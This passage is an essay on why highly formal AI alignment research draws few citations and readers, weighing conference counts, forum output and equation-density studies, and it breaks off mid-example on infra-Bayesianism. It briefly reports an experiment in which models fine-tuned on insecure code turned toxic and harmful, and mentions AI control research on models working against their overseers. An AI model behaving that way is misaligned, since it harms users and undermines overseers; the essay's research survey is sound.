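# Why highly formal AI alignment research often gets little engagement, and how that shapes the field

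## What formal alignment research is and what counts as engagement

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers and users intend, even once the systems become more capable than the people overseeing them. Researchers study how a system can come to pursue something else, and how to detect or prevent that.

Formal alignment research mainly produces definitions, theorems and proofs, while empirical alignment research mainly produces experiments or measurements on trained AI systems. Formal work has a reputation for having few readers and even fewer people who build on it. Testing that reputation takes care because "few readers" can mean several things.

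### A theorem and an experiment

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that, under certain assumptions, an agent cannot become good at many multi-step tasks without learning how its environment works. Their environment has finitely many states, a route from every state to every other, and rules that never change. A world model is then a table of the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. The agent receives a goal, such as "reach this state, then that one", and acts. Its competence is described by the depth n, which is the longest chain of sub-goals it can handle, and the failure rate δ. On every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible.

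The proof works by questioning the agent. Take one transition whose probability q is unknown. Give the agent an either-or goal: try the action many times, and see the transition either at most k times or more than k times. The agent's first move reveals which option it has chosen, and a competent agent chooses the likelier one. Now raise k step by step. The agent switches options at roughly the number of times the transition tends to occur, and dividing that number by the number of tries gives an estimate of q. Repeating this for every transition recovers the whole table from behaviour alone, with an error of at most

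√( 2q(1 − q) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For q = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, we can estimate q to within about 0.105 from an agent that handles goals of depth 51. To estimate it ten times as precisely, we need an agent that handles goals of depth 5,001.

The empirical example is a 2025 experiment by Betley and colleagues, which *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises. They fine-tuned several language models (trained them further on a small extra dataset) on answers containing code with security holes. The models then wrote insecure code, as expected, but they also behaved in toxic and harmful ways on general prompts. Training on secure code did not have this effect, nor did training on insecure code that the prompts framed as educational.

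The theorem applies to every agent that meets its assumptions, whatever its design, but it doesn't establish whether any real system meets them. The experiment did test real systems, though it is unclear how far the effect extends beyond those models.

The line between the two kinds of work is blurred, since many papers contain both. Richens and colleagues also trained agents in a randomly generated world of 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing useful about them. A simplified version of the extraction procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank with goal depth at the rate the theorem would suggest. The paper counts as formal because the theorem is its main product. The Alignment Journal, a new venue that began inviting manuscripts in September 2026, has a handy test for work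 of this sort: the significance of the claim should survive "the deletion of any particular model, dataset, or benchmark". Delete the 20-state world and the theorem still stands. Delete the fine-tuned models and little remains of the finding about insecure code. (The journal's scope is somewhat wider than formal work, as it also admits conceptual arguments "precise enough to be wrong".)

Some formal researchers run no experiments. Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, describes days of reading mathematics books, pacing, and trying to formulate and prove theorems. He wants to understand powerful agents, which do not exist yet, and he thinks current models do not display the phenomenon he cares about. He compares this work to that of Alan Turing, who worked out what computation is without needing experiments. Altair adds that experiments on existing models can be useful in other parts of AI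 safety, where the questions are different.

### The main formal programmes

Formal work comes mostly in research programmes: lines of work with their own aims, concepts and notation, often under the lead of one or two people. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, an annual survey of the field, covers the first five of these under theory:

- Agent foundations: the largely mathematical study of what agents, goals and reasoning are, which began mostly at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).
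- The learning-theoretic agenda: Vanessa Kosoy's attempt at a mathematical theory of intelligent agents, humans included, that would support provable guarantees of alignment.
- Natural abstractions: a theory of how learners form concepts, and of when one learner's concepts translate into another's.
- Heuristic explanations: formal accounts of why a neural network behaves as it does, precise enough to predict when an unfamiliar input will trigger extreme behaviour.
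- Asymptotic guarantees: proofs that a safety process with enough good human data, training time and network capacity will, in the limit, meet a stated specification.
- Singular learning theory: the mathematics of statistical models in which many parameter settings produce the same behaviour, which Daniel Murfet and others apply to how neural networks learn and generalise.

The programmes differ in how close they stay to existing systems. Singular learning theory is paired with experimental work called developmental interpretability, which looks for abrupt structural changes in networks during training. Agent foundations often starts much further away, from idealisations such as AIXI, a theoretical agent that does reasonably well in every computable environment but could not itself run on any computer. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an introduction to the problems of agent foundations, stresses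 that AIXI stands outside its environment and must be larger than it, whereas a real agent is a small part of the world it reasons about.

### Where the work appears

Much formal work first appears as posts on LessWrong, a discussion site, and on the Alignment Forum, its more restricted sister site for alignment research. Arnold's *Announcing AlignmentForum.org Beta* names agentfoundations.org as the earlier home of highly technical discussion and says the new site would be easier to maintain and broader in scope. Other work goes to arXiv, where researchers post papers before or without peer review. Some reaches conferences. Richens and colleagues published at the International Conference on Machine Learning, and AAAI, a large general AI conference, set a separate timetable for AI alignment papers at its 2026 meeting.

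The people starting the new journal say that none of these venues suits formal work especially well, though they have an obvious interest in saying so. In *An alignment journal coming soon*, MacKinlay and Riedel (2026) describe work that deserves a more rigorous assessment than a blog post gets but doesn't fit a machine learning conference, for instance because it improves no score on a standard benchmark. In a later post, the Alignment Journal adds that traditional journals are often unfamiliar with the problems that motivate alignment research, and that forums are fast but often provide deep expert review only for the most popular work.

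The choice of venue also affects citation counts, so a low count for formal work partly reflects where its authors publish. A citation index such as Google Scholar collects scholarly documents and matches the entries in their reference lists. A forum post usually has no permanent identifier like those journals assign, and it refers to earlier posts through hyperlinks, which such an index mostly ignores. Ten later posts can therefore extend a result without adding a citation to its record. Coverage of the posts themselves is also patchy. In a discussion under *Google Scholar is now listing some EA Forum posts*, one user searched for pages from the Effective Altruism Forum, another sister site, and found only about 48. Some authors turn their posts into preprints to get around this, though arXiv's moderators reject some of them.

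### Four kinds of engagement

Engagement is what other people do with a piece of work. They can cite it, which takes one line in a reference list, or comment on it in a forum thread or published reply. They can produce follow-up, which is later work that extends, tests or corrects the original. They can also use a formal result by applying it to a system, experiment, policy or market, without working on the theory.

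These four can easily occur without one another, as citations of the world-model theorem show. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a paper about training language models to simulate the environments that AI agents act in, cites Richens and colleagues for the main result that general agents must have learned a world model, so world models are necessary as well as useful. Elsewhere, it cites the same work for the idea that an agent able to predict the effects of its actions can in principle do no worse than one that cannot. This second claim is sensible, but it infers competence from a world model, whereas the theorem infers a world model from competence. Neither citation needs the error bound or the extraction procedure, so someone could have written both after reading only the abstract.

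*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026), by contrast, is a follow-up that had to rework the original proof. That proof assumed that the agent sees the full state of its environment and never acts at random. Cifuentes removed both assumptions, though for agents that randomise he needed a failure rate below one half and obtained a somewhat worse estimate of the environment. He also showed that a less general agent is enough, because the number of goals it must be competent at grows exponentially with depth rather than doubly exponentially. Yet a citation index counts his paper and the Qwen paper as one citation each.

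Using the result would be a different kind of engagement. Richens and colleagues suggest running the procedure on agents that already accept goals in the theorem's logical language, then inspecting the recovered world models to debug the agents' behaviour. An engineer could do this without following the proof.

A much older result, Conant and Ashby's "good regulator theorem" of 1970, proves less than the idea it is famous for, that anything able to control a system must contain a model of it. Richens and colleagues call the theorem influential, but point out that it shows that, under several strong assumptions, an agent that minimises the entropy (roughly, the unpredictability) of its environment must follow a deterministic policy, meaning that it always responds to a given state in the same way. A policy of taking the same action in every state is deterministic, and hardly anyone would call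 that a model of the world.

The number of comments doesn't always match other measures of engagement. On LessWrong's *Agent foundations* page, a formal paper that Kosoy posted in April 2026 has 82 points from readers' votes but 2 comments, so readers can approve of a paper without discussing it. Altair's essay drew a critical reply, which the replier introduced as "significantly longer than the post". That reply is serious engagement, most of it disagreement, and would not be included in a citation count.

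### When reading pays

Engaging with more than a work's slogan usually starts with deciding to read it. As a simple rule, a person reads a work when p × v exceeds c, where p is the chance that the work matters to them, v is its value to them if it does, and c is the number of hours they need to understand it well enough to judge or use it. The value v can also be measured in hours.

Suppose a researcher who builds monitoring systems for AI agents comes across a long formal paper. She thinks there is a 5% chance that it bears on her work, and that if it does, it would save her 200 hours. The expected saving is 0.05 × 200 = 10 hours. Reading the paper properly would take 30 hours, so by her own estimates she is right to skip it. If someone published a clear explanation that took 6 hours to read, she should read that. If a colleague's experiment raised the chance of relevance to 20%, the expected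 saving would rise to 40 hours and the original paper would be worth reading.

Suppose 50 researchers are in her position, and one careful reader could check the result and write up what it means for all of them. This would be worth 0.05 × 200 × 50 = 500 hours to the field, and would take 30 hours, or somewhat more with the writing. It would still be worth only 10 hours to the reader, unless somebody paid or credited them for it.

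Each proposed explanation for low engagement with formal work affects a different part of this rule. Difficult notation and long prerequisites raise c. Doubts about whether theorems on idealised agents apply to real AI systems lower p. Weak rewards for reading, reviewing and extending other people's proofs leave v lower for the reader than for the field. MacKinlay and Riedel describe this last problem when they call peer review a public good that is in short supply because reviewers have too little incentive to provide it.

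Whether low engagement is a mistake depends on which explanation is right. If p is low because the theorems have little bearing on AI systems, readers are right to skip them, and clearer writing would mostly help them see this sooner. If the obstacle is c, or the gap between private and shared value, valuable results could go unread even though each reader is choosing sensibly.

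## What the counts show: citations, comments and follow-up

We should check that formal work really does get less engagement before asking why. Nobody seems to have published a direct comparison of how often researchers cite formal and empirical alignment work, though it wouldn't be hard to make one. Someone could label a few hundred papers by their main product, look up their citations and compare papers of the same age.

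Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, came closest to comparing citations for formal and other safety research. They searched two large research indexes in November 2023, followed up references from 11 influential papers, and kept 383 papers on AI safety after screening. They sorted these into theoretical and applied, and recorded each paper's Google Scholar citations as of 27 January 2024. But they used the citations only to choose representative papers, and didn't compare the two groups. Their theoretical group would also have been a poor proxy for formal work, because it includes philosophical arguments, literature reviews and untested frameworks. Only about 10% of the 383 papers (38) present algorithms with proofs, such as error bounds or guarantees that a system will respect some constraint.

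Other surveys divide the field by topic. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) counts papers and citations in eight areas of safety and reliability, such as alignment and testing, so a theorem about alignment and an experiment on alignment can be counted in the same area. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) sets out a plan to check research practices in at least 30 alignment papers. The sample comes from training on human feedback, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), interpretability and robustness, which are mainly empirical.

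Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how separate the AI safety and AI ethics research communities are. They mapped who writes papers with whom, using 6,442 papers from 12 conferences, and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one community. They preferred co-authorship to citations because a citation is a noisy sign of how a reader received a work. It would be interesting to repeat this for formal and empirical researchers, but keep authors who have only one paper in the set. Roytburg and Miller dropped them, which left 4,564 of 20,690 authors, and that filter could remove much of a field that publishes only a few conference papers a year.

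So the evidence on engagement is indirect. It starts with how much formal work there is to engage with.

### Formal work at conferences

A 2026 classification covers all 55,794 papers accepted at three leading machine learning conferences, ICLR (2019 to 2026), ICML (2019 to 2026) and NeurIPS (2019 to 2025). A language model used each paper's title and abstract to classify it as about AI safety or not, and gave each safety paper one of 17 subject labels. It classified 2,328 papers as safety. Of these, 27 (1.2%) were in agent foundations and 657 (28%) were in interpretability, which studies what happens inside neural networks.

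Silva and Oduro (2026) found a similar figure in *Whose Safety?*, a study of how safety research treats race. Of the 2,182 safety papers in their data, drawn from ten conferences from 2020 to 2025, 37 (1.7%) were on agent foundations. The agreement is weaker evidence than two independent counts would provide, because both classifications used DeepSeek models that read only titles and abstracts, and three of the conferences are in both samples. Silva and Oduro reran a sample with a model from a different family, and the two models agreed on 98% of papers about whether the paper belonged to safety or ethics at all. But with only 37 agent foundations papers, a few wrong labels would noticeably change the share.

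In Silva and Oduro's data, agent foundations fell from 17.6% of safety papers in 2020 (about 6 of 34) to 0.6% in 2025 (about 8 of 1,282). Its share fell because the rest of safety research grew from about 28 papers a year to about 1,274.

Agent foundations is also only one part of formal work, and a classifier that gives each paper a single label will put some theorems in other categories. *Prover-Estimator Debate*, for example, is a 2025 paper that mainly proves results about how two AI systems could argue in front of a weaker judge. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* lists it among methods that treat the model as a black box, next to experiments on language models. A theorem from singular learning theory could easily be labeled interpretability. The true share of formal papers at these conferences is therefore higher than 1.2% or 1.7%, though probably still small.

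A research area can have the attention of the people who build the most capable AI systems and still hardly appear at machine learning conferences. The 2026 classification has few papers in two mainly empirical areas. It has 9 on AI control, which tries to get useful work safely out of models that may be working against their overseers, and 5 on model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave. Yet the shallow review lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute among the groups working on control.

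### Formal work elsewhere

The results look different when forum posts are counted. For *Understanding AI alignment research*, Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) collected Alignment Forum posts up to March 2022 and alignment papers from arXiv. They used a language model to turn each title and abstract into a list of numbers representing its content, then used an algorithm to sort the articles into five clusters. The largest cluster, which they called "alignment foundations", contained 988 of the 3,201 articles. Its articles appeared mostly on the forum, while applied work on agents and language models appeared mostly on arXiv.

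That 31% isn't directly comparable with the 1.2% at conferences. The data end before most of the recent growth in empirical work, a forum post is usually a smaller piece of research than a conference paper, and the cluster includes more than formal work. Kirchner and colleagues describe its subject as establishing "formal and robust conceptual foundations", and plenty of posts with that aim contain no theorem. Still, the 31% shows that formal and conceptual researchers were producing a lot of work in a venue that citation indexes mostly don't cover.

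They were also few. The five most prolific authors in the foundations cluster were Stuart Armstrong with 154 articles, Scott Garrabrant with 95, Abram Demski with 94, John Wentworth with 57 and the pseudonymous Diffractor with 44. That adds up to 444 articles, or 45% of the cluster, if none of the five wrote together. In the cluster on language models and similar tools, the top five account for at most 75 of 593 articles, or 13%. Follow-up has to come from other people, and when a few authors write nearly half of an area's articles, many of the people best able to extend a result are already busy with results of their own.

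More recent output counts look surprisingly even between formal and empirical agendas. The shallow review lists 10 papers from 2025 for agent foundations, 10 for natural abstractions, 6 for the learning-theoretic agenda, 5 for heuristic explanations and 4 for asymptotic guarantees. Among empirical agendas, it lists 18 outputs for unlearning (removing particular knowledge or abilities from a trained model) but only 4 for steering (adjusting a model's internal activity or word probabilities while it runs).

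I would not read much into this evenness, because the lists are samples. The reviewers spent about two hours on each entry. They list 16 outputs for methods that adjust a model after its initial training, but estimate that more than 500 people at AI companies do this kind of work in some sense. They also say they mostly captured problems that someone could already write a paper on, which may leave out some early theoretical work.

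### Citations

Riedel and Deibel's *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, released in December 2020, is probably the best starting point for comparing citations. (TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI that would profoundly change society.) Riedel and Deibel aimed to include every paper, book and report that safety-focused organisations produced from 2016 to 2020, about 360 items, and added about 570 others. Nearly every item that can have a Google Scholar citation count has one. However, they divided the items only into technical research and "meta" research, such as forecasting and governance. Agent foundations and robustness experiments both count as technical, so anyone comparing their citations would have to relabel the papers first.

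Even then, the choice of papers could decide the result. Riedel and Deibel point out that papers on the border of their subject, such as those on interpretability, have wider audiences and can dominate the citation counts. A machine learning researcher with no interest in alignment may cite a useful interpretability method, but is much less likely to need a theorem about idealised agents. One reader noticed that the database contained a 2019 paper on robustness but not another from the same year by the same first author, which had four times the citations. Only the included paper had co-authors at DeepMind, one of the listed organisations. The omitted paper would have topped the 2019 list by a wide margin.

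Publication dates can also make citation counts misleading. MIRI had stopped publishing its research by default, and apart from blog posts, its only 2020 papers in the database had been available as preprints for years. One of them, the decision theory paper *Cheating Death in Damascus*, was online by 2017. The database dates it to 2020, when it was formally published, so it looks like a new paper with several years' worth of citations. In a field that publishes slowly, this would make formal work look better cited than it is.

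Citation averages for the whole field are a poor guide to how much engagement formal alignment research gets. In *Still a drop in the bucket*, the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a research data project at Georgetown University, found that the average AI safety article had 28 citations, compared with 16 for the average AI article. But ETO used a very broad definition of safety, covering about 45,000 articles from 2018 to 2023, and didn't split them into subfields. A few papers with thousands of citations can also raise the average far above what a typical paper receives.

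Those few papers do seem to be mostly empirical. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, began a survey from four papers they considered canonical, each with more than 1,000 Google Scholar citations. One is about training agents from human preferences, and the other three are about making language models more helpful or less harmful. They chose the papers partly by judgement and for their relevance to value alignment specifically, so the list is not a ranking. Unlike most theorems, the four papers describe methods that anyone training a language model might use, and people who use a method normally cite it.

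Another approach is to compare individual papers from the same year, such as *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant and colleagues, 2016) and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei and colleagues, 2016), which appeared on arXiv within three months of each other. *Logical Induction* presents an algorithm that assigns reasonable probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved or refuted them. Its arXiv page lists 2 links from blogs, compared with 8 for *Concrete Problems*.

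This is a poor test because ten links are very few and because the two papers are different kinds of work. *Concrete Problems* is a research agenda, not an experiment, by people at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. Olah (2016), in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, described it as an attempt to ground worries about AI in real machine learning research. It offered a large existing community a set of problems to work on, and papers that take up those problems have an obvious reason to cite it. *Logical Induction* answered a question that few people had been asking. MIRI evidently expected readers to find it demanding, since its *New paper* (2016) suggests that they might start with an abridged version.

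The small number of links also doesn't show how carefully some people read the paper. A blog on mathematics and physics explained the problem and the paper's criterion to its readers. On LessWrong, a commenter made an objection to the proposed name "Garrabrant induction" that required reading more than the abstract. The name was meant to contrast a computable method with the uncomputable Solomonoff induction, but the commenter pointed out that each method has both computable and uncomputable versions, so the contrast was misleading.

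### Allowing for the size of the field

A formal paper may have few citations because few people work on anything related. A September 2025 list of technical AI safety organisations gives a rough idea of how few. It has 620 full-time staff at active organisations, of whom 8 are in agent foundations (5 at Dovetail Research, 2 at CORAL and 1 at Orthogonal). These figures exclude MIRI's 10 staff because its technical work is listed as having closed in 2024.

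| Count | Period | Agent or alignment foundations | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS (2026 classification) | 2019–2026 | 27 of 2,328 | 1.2% |
| Safety papers at ten conferences (Silva and Oduro) | 2020–2025 | 37 of 2,182 | 1.7% |
| Staff at technical safety organisations | September 2025 | 8 of 620 | 1.3% |
| Alignment Forum posts and arXiv papers (Kirchner and colleagues) | to 2022 | 988 of 3,201 | 31% |

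The headcount is approximate. It relies on organisations' websites and some guesswork, gives each organisation a single category, and misses many university researchers who don't describe their work as AI safety. The formal share also depends on which organisations count as formal. Adding the 4 staff of the Alignment Research Center, which works on heuristic explanations, and the 8 at Timaeus, which works on singular learning theory but appears under interpretability, raises it to 20 of 620, or 3.2%.

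On the narrow definition, agent foundations has about 1.3% of the staff and 1.2% of the conference papers, so its researchers seem to publish at conferences about as often as their number would suggest. The match may be partly luck, because most safety papers at these conferences come from people outside the listed organisations. These figures also don't measure how many people read each paper.

If researchers were as willing to cite formal work as anything else, a small field would get fewer citations in total, but not necessarily fewer per paper. Suppose every paper cites five earlier papers in its own area, and each area's yearly output stays constant. Papers in a tiny area would then get as many citations on average as papers in a huge one, because the tiny area has fewer papers citing earlier work but also fewer papers to cite.

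Raw citation counts are misleading when areas grow at different rates. Suppose that every 2025 paper in Silva and Oduro's data cites five earlier papers in the data, all from its own area. The 8 agent foundations papers would make 40 citations to 29 earlier papers, or about 1.4 each. The other 1,274 safety papers would make 6,370 citations to 871 earlier papers, or about 7.3 each. Agent foundations would get only about a fifth as many citations per paper, even though every 2025 paper cites the same number of papers. A raw gap of that size would therefore be weak evidence that people are ignoring formal papers.

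A field grows partly because of engagement. Money and jobs attract people, but people also enter a field because they read something in it and want to take it further. So if we correct for all of the growth, we also remove some of the effect we want to measure.

The example also leaves out citations from other areas. If one in ten of the 1,274 other papers cited a single agent foundations paper, that would add about 127 citations and raise the average from 1.4 to 5.8. If only one in a hundred did, the average would rise to about 1.8. A small field can't supply many citations itself, so it matters how often researchers outside formal work find a reason to engage with it, but none of the available counts measures that.

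### How much of the claim survives

The counts support a fairly weak version of the claim that formal alignment research gets little engagement. Formal work is a small share of safety researchers' conference papers, and the most cited alignment papers seem to be mostly about training methods. Formal papers probably also get fewer citations each, since the rest of the field has grown much faster, but nobody has measured the gap. Nor has anyone tested the stronger claim that researchers pass over formal papers when they would have read equally relevant empirical ones.

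Some formal papers are exceptions. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh used citation counts to choose two influential papers for each of eight types of risk, and both papers for undesirable behaviour by AI systems are formal. One is about corrigibility (accepting correction or shutdown) in agents that maximise a utility function, and the other is about agents that can modify their own code. However, this was the smallest of the eight categories, so the papers had less competition than they would have had in a category such as robustness to noisy data.

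*Embedded Agency*, one of the best-known pieces of writing on agent foundations, is a different sort of exception. It explains unsolved problems in the field largely in ordinary prose, with very little mathematics. The theorem about world models has a similar advantage, since its main conclusion fits in one sentence. These cases suggest that formal ideas can spread when someone states them plainly, but they aren't evidence that many people check the mathematics.

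Forum comments and votes could help show whether formal research gets little engagement because it takes too much effort to read or because readers doubt its relevance. When a reader asked about better data on forum posts, Riedel and Deibel replied that comment and upvote counts would be very useful. A good test would compare a proof-heavy post, a plain explanation of the same result and an experimental post, all from about the same time. Kosoy's April 2026 paper, which has 82 points and 2 comments, could be the proof-heavy post. If the explanation attracted far more discussion than the proof, the effort of reading would probably be an obstacle. If people ignored both and discussed the experiment, doubts about relevance would be a more likely explanation.

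## The cost of reading: notation, prerequisites and length

The simplest explanation for low engagement is that formal work takes too long to read. Nobody seems to have timed alignment researchers reading proofs, so the best evidence comes from other sciences, where several people have compared the number of equations in papers with how often those papers are cited.

### Equations and citations in biology

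In *Heavy use of equations impedes communication among biologists*, Fawcett and Higginson (2012) studied all 649 papers published in 1998 by three leading journals in ecology and evolution. They measured each paper's equation density, the number of equations on their own lines divided by the number of pages, and counted its citations as of May 2011, excluding self-citations. The papers averaged 0.43 equations per page and 45 citations, and only 247 had any equations.

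They also looked at whether the citing papers were theoretical, counting a paper as theoretical if its title or abstract contained "model" or a variant, apart from phrases such as "model organism". When they checked 200 citing papers by hand, this rule had classified 84.5% of them correctly.

The analysis used a negative binomial model, which suits counts that vary much more than they would by chance alone. Citation counts vary this much because a well-cited paper tends to attract still more citations. After adjusting for a paper's length and journal, the model multiplies its expected citations by a factor for each extra equation per page. A factor of 0.72 means 28% fewer citations. The brackets below give 95% confidence intervals.

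| Citations from | Extra equation per page in the main text | Extra equation per page in an appendix |
|---|---|---|
| All papers | 0.72 (0.57–0.92) | 0.99 (0.65–1.52) |
| Non-theoretical papers | 0.65 (0.50–0.84) | 1.07 (0.68–1.70) |
| Theoretical papers | 0.96 (0.73–1.26) | 0.98 (0.60–1.61) |

Most of the loss came from non-theoretical papers, which cited a paper 35% less often for each extra equation per page in its main text. Citations from theoretical papers did not change significantly. The overall result held among the 247 papers that had equations, so biologists weren't just avoiding any paper with mathematics.

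If paper length is ignored, these figures imply that two extra equations per page would leave a paper with 0.72² = 52% of its citations, so 45 citations would become about 23. But length probably matters. In the model, the effect of equations can vary with length, and the published coefficients imply that 0.72 is the factor for a paper of zero pages. (The model's baseline of about 29 citations is too far below the average to describe a paper of normal length.) Each page then raises the factor by about 2%. For a ten-page paper it would be roughly 0.72 × 1.02¹⁰ = 0.88, and two extra equations per page would leave 77% of the citations. The 2% is a rough estimate and not statistically significant, but the loss for a typical paper was probably smaller than the famous 28%.

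Fawcett and Higginson suggested that authors explain more between equations, or move some equations to an appendix, where they found no effect on citations. The evidence for the appendix is weak, because the confidence interval for all citations runs from a loss of about a third to a gain of about a half, which includes the 28% loss they found for equations in the main text.

### What the equations stand for

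Three letters in the same journal objected to the study later that year. The most important objection for alignment, made in Gibbons (2012), *Do not throw equations out with the theory bathwater*, is that papers with more equations usually contain more theory, and biologists may be less interested in theory than in experiments. Gibbons thought this might be rational, since most proposed theories are probably wrong. We can't tell from citation counts whether readers found a paper too hard (a high c in the reading rule) or expected too little from it (a low p).

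Gibbons also reran the analysis. The original model assumed that equations had the same effect in all three journals. When he let the effect differ, the model fitted better, even after a penalty for its extra terms. In *The American Naturalist*, which he described as generally more theoretical than one of the other two, the factor was 2.1, so citations went up with equation density. That figure shouldn't be taken too literally, because his model also included paper length, but the result suggests that the effect of equations on citations depends on a journal's readers.

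The other two letters blamed the problem on readers' training. Chitnis and Smith (2012), in *Mathematical illiteracy impedes progress in biology*, cited their own model of malaria immunity, which they had expressed entirely in analogies. They had never managed to describe it formally, so they considered it more or less useless for further research. They also disliked the advice to move equations to appendices. They argued that authors would then explain the equations less carefully, reviewers would be less likely to check them, and readers would make less effort to understand them.

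*No evidence that equations cause impeded communication among biologists* (Fernandes, 2012) points out that removing the equations might make a paper unintelligible even to experts, in which case it would still get few citations. Fernandes also doubted that citations show understanding. Fisher's work on P values uses few equations and is so well known that people no longer cite it, yet scientists routinely misunderstand P values. Fernandes added that Feynman's popular book on quantum electrodynamics lets people without mathematics understand the subject, but that they will never be able to work in it. Similarly, a plain account of an alignment theorem could attract citations and comments without attracting anyone able to extend the proof.

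### The same question in physics

If poor mathematical training were the whole explanation, the effect should disappear among physicists. Kollmer, Pöschel and Gallas (2015), in *Are physicists afraid of mathematics?*, tested this on the first 1,000 articles from each of two volumes of *Physical Review Letters*, from 2005 and 2010. The articles are about four pages long and have no appendices, so differences in length hardly matter. When the articles were grouped by equation density, average citations fell slightly as density rose under the biologists' groupings, but looked flat under finer ones. Kollmer, Pöschel and Gallas concluded that there was no significant effect.

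*Are physicists afraid of mathematics?* judged significance by eye, from error bars showing the standard deviation. The standard deviation measures how much individual papers vary, but the question was how precisely we know the average. With hundreds of papers, the average can be quite precise even when the papers vary enormously. The paper also argued that the biology result depended on how Fawcett and Higginson had grouped their data. Higginson and Fawcett (2016) replied in *Comment on ‘Are physicists afraid of mathematics?’* that they had used groups only to draw the graphs, and that the model treated density as a continuous number.

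In *Statistical Analysis of the Effect of Equations on Citations*, Higginson and Fawcett applied their method to data on 1,906 physics papers, which averaged 1.24 equations per page and 31 citations. Each extra equation per page was associated with 6% fewer citations (a factor of 0.94, with a confidence interval of 0.90 to 0.98). For papers with fewer than 100 citations, the drop was 8%. At the 6% rate, a paper with two extra equations per page, or eight in a four-page letter, would get 88% as many citations (0.94²), or about 27 instead of 31.

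The fairest comparison is with a biology paper of the same length. At four pages, the biology model gives a drop of about 22% per equation, still more than three times the drop in physics. Readers' training could explain the difference, but so could physicists' greater interest in theory.

Kollmer, Pöschel and Gallas (2016) answered in *Reply to comment on ‘Are physicists afraid of mathematics?’* that the data were too noisy to identify a trend, and that a correlation wouldn't show a cause anyway. The first point is weak because the data, though too noisy to predict how many citations one paper will get, can still show a small difference between averages. The second point is right, and it applies to both analyses.

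In Physics World's *Do physicists avoid reading papers with lots of equations?* (2016), Fawcett suggested that busy scientists, even distinguished physics professors, skip articles that take too much effort to digest. Kollmer replied that theoretical and experimental areas have different numbers of researchers, which could also produce the correlation between more equations and fewer citations. Neither study controlled for research area. Higginson and Fawcett nevertheless calculated that 45 moderately cited, equation-dense physics papers would have gained a total of 476 citations with half the density of equations, an estimate that holds only if the equations caused the lower citation counts.

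Kollmer's explanation makes these figures hard to apply to alignment, because the small size and slow growth of agent foundations would lower its citations even if everyone found its papers easy to read. Many formal alignment papers also have several equations on every page, whereas the average biology paper had fewer than one per page, so applying the 28% figure to them means extrapolating well beyond most of the data. The biology and physics results make it plausible that notation puts some readers off, but they can't be used to estimate how many readers alignment theorists lose.

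### Readability in machine learning

Machine learning is closer to alignment, but the studies there measure other things. *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (Rangarajan and Krishnan, 2026) compares the most cited 10% of NeurIPS papers from each year with the least cited 10%. It measures the readability of their titles and abstracts with 15 formulas and simple counts, and the highly cited papers did better on 12.

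The differences were very small. On Flesch Reading Ease, a 100-point scale on which higher scores mean easier text, the most cited papers averaged 20.8 and the least cited 18.7. Both scores are typical of very difficult academic prose. The formula uses only sentence and word length, and over half of the gap comes from the most cited papers having sentences about one word shorter. That alone is unlikely to earn a paper many citations. Authors who write slightly shorter sentences probably also differ in other ways, such as experience or choice of topic. The study didn't count equations, so it provides little evidence about the main difficulty of a formal paper.

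Reproduction time is probably a better measure of how hard a paper is to use. Edward Raff spent eight years trying to reimplement the results of 255 machine learning papers independently of their authors, and succeeded with 162. In *Research Reproducibility as a Survival Analysis* (2021), he worked out how many days 90 of the successes took. He then estimated which features of a paper went with faster reproduction, using survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live. This method can include the failures as papers that would have taken longer than the time he had already spent on them.

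In the simpler of his two models, an "excellent" readability rating cut reproduction time by a factor of about 4.5, and a "low" rating lengthened it by a factor of about 3.7. The ratings were subjective, though, and a paper may seem more readable once you have got it to work.

The effect of equations was non-linear. Papers without any took longer to reproduce, while up to about five per page were associated with shorter times. More proofs were also associated with shorter times, up to about one proof for every two pages. This is roughly what Fernandes would have expected, since readers can mention a method without its equations but need to know exactly what to compute when they implement it.

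These results come from one reader, and the day counts include breaks when he was working on something else. Raff also warns against extending them to purely theoretical papers, which weren't in his sample. Even so, they give reason to doubt that formal researchers would gain users just by cutting equations.

### Infra-Bayesianism

Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of learning and decision-making that Vanessa Kosoy and the pseudonymous Diffractor introduced in 2020 as part of Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda. It is a useful example from alignment because many readers like it and several people have tried to explain it to others.

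A standard Bayesian agent starts with a collection of hypotheses, each of which fully describes how its environment behaves, and gives more probability to those that predict well. This works well if one of the hypotheses is true. But the real world contains the agent, and is more complicated than any agent in it. Kosoy explained in a podcast interview with Filan (2021) that an agent can't have a perfect model even of itself, because it would have to model itself doing the modelling, and so on without end.

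An infra-Bayesian hypothesis doesn't have to describe the whole world. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (Diffractor, 2020) gives the example of the hypothesis that every other bit in a stream of data is 0. Many environments fit this hypothesis, one for each way the other bits could behave, and the agent doesn't assign probabilities to them. It judges each policy by its expected reward in the environment where that policy does worst, and chooses the policy for which this reward is highest.

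This becomes hard to follow once the agent learns something, as another of Diffractor's examples shows. The agent sees the result of a fair coin flip and says "heads" or "tails", without knowing which of two environments it is in. In COPY, it gets 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, if the coin shows tails, it gets 0.5 whatever it says, and if the coin shows heads, it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

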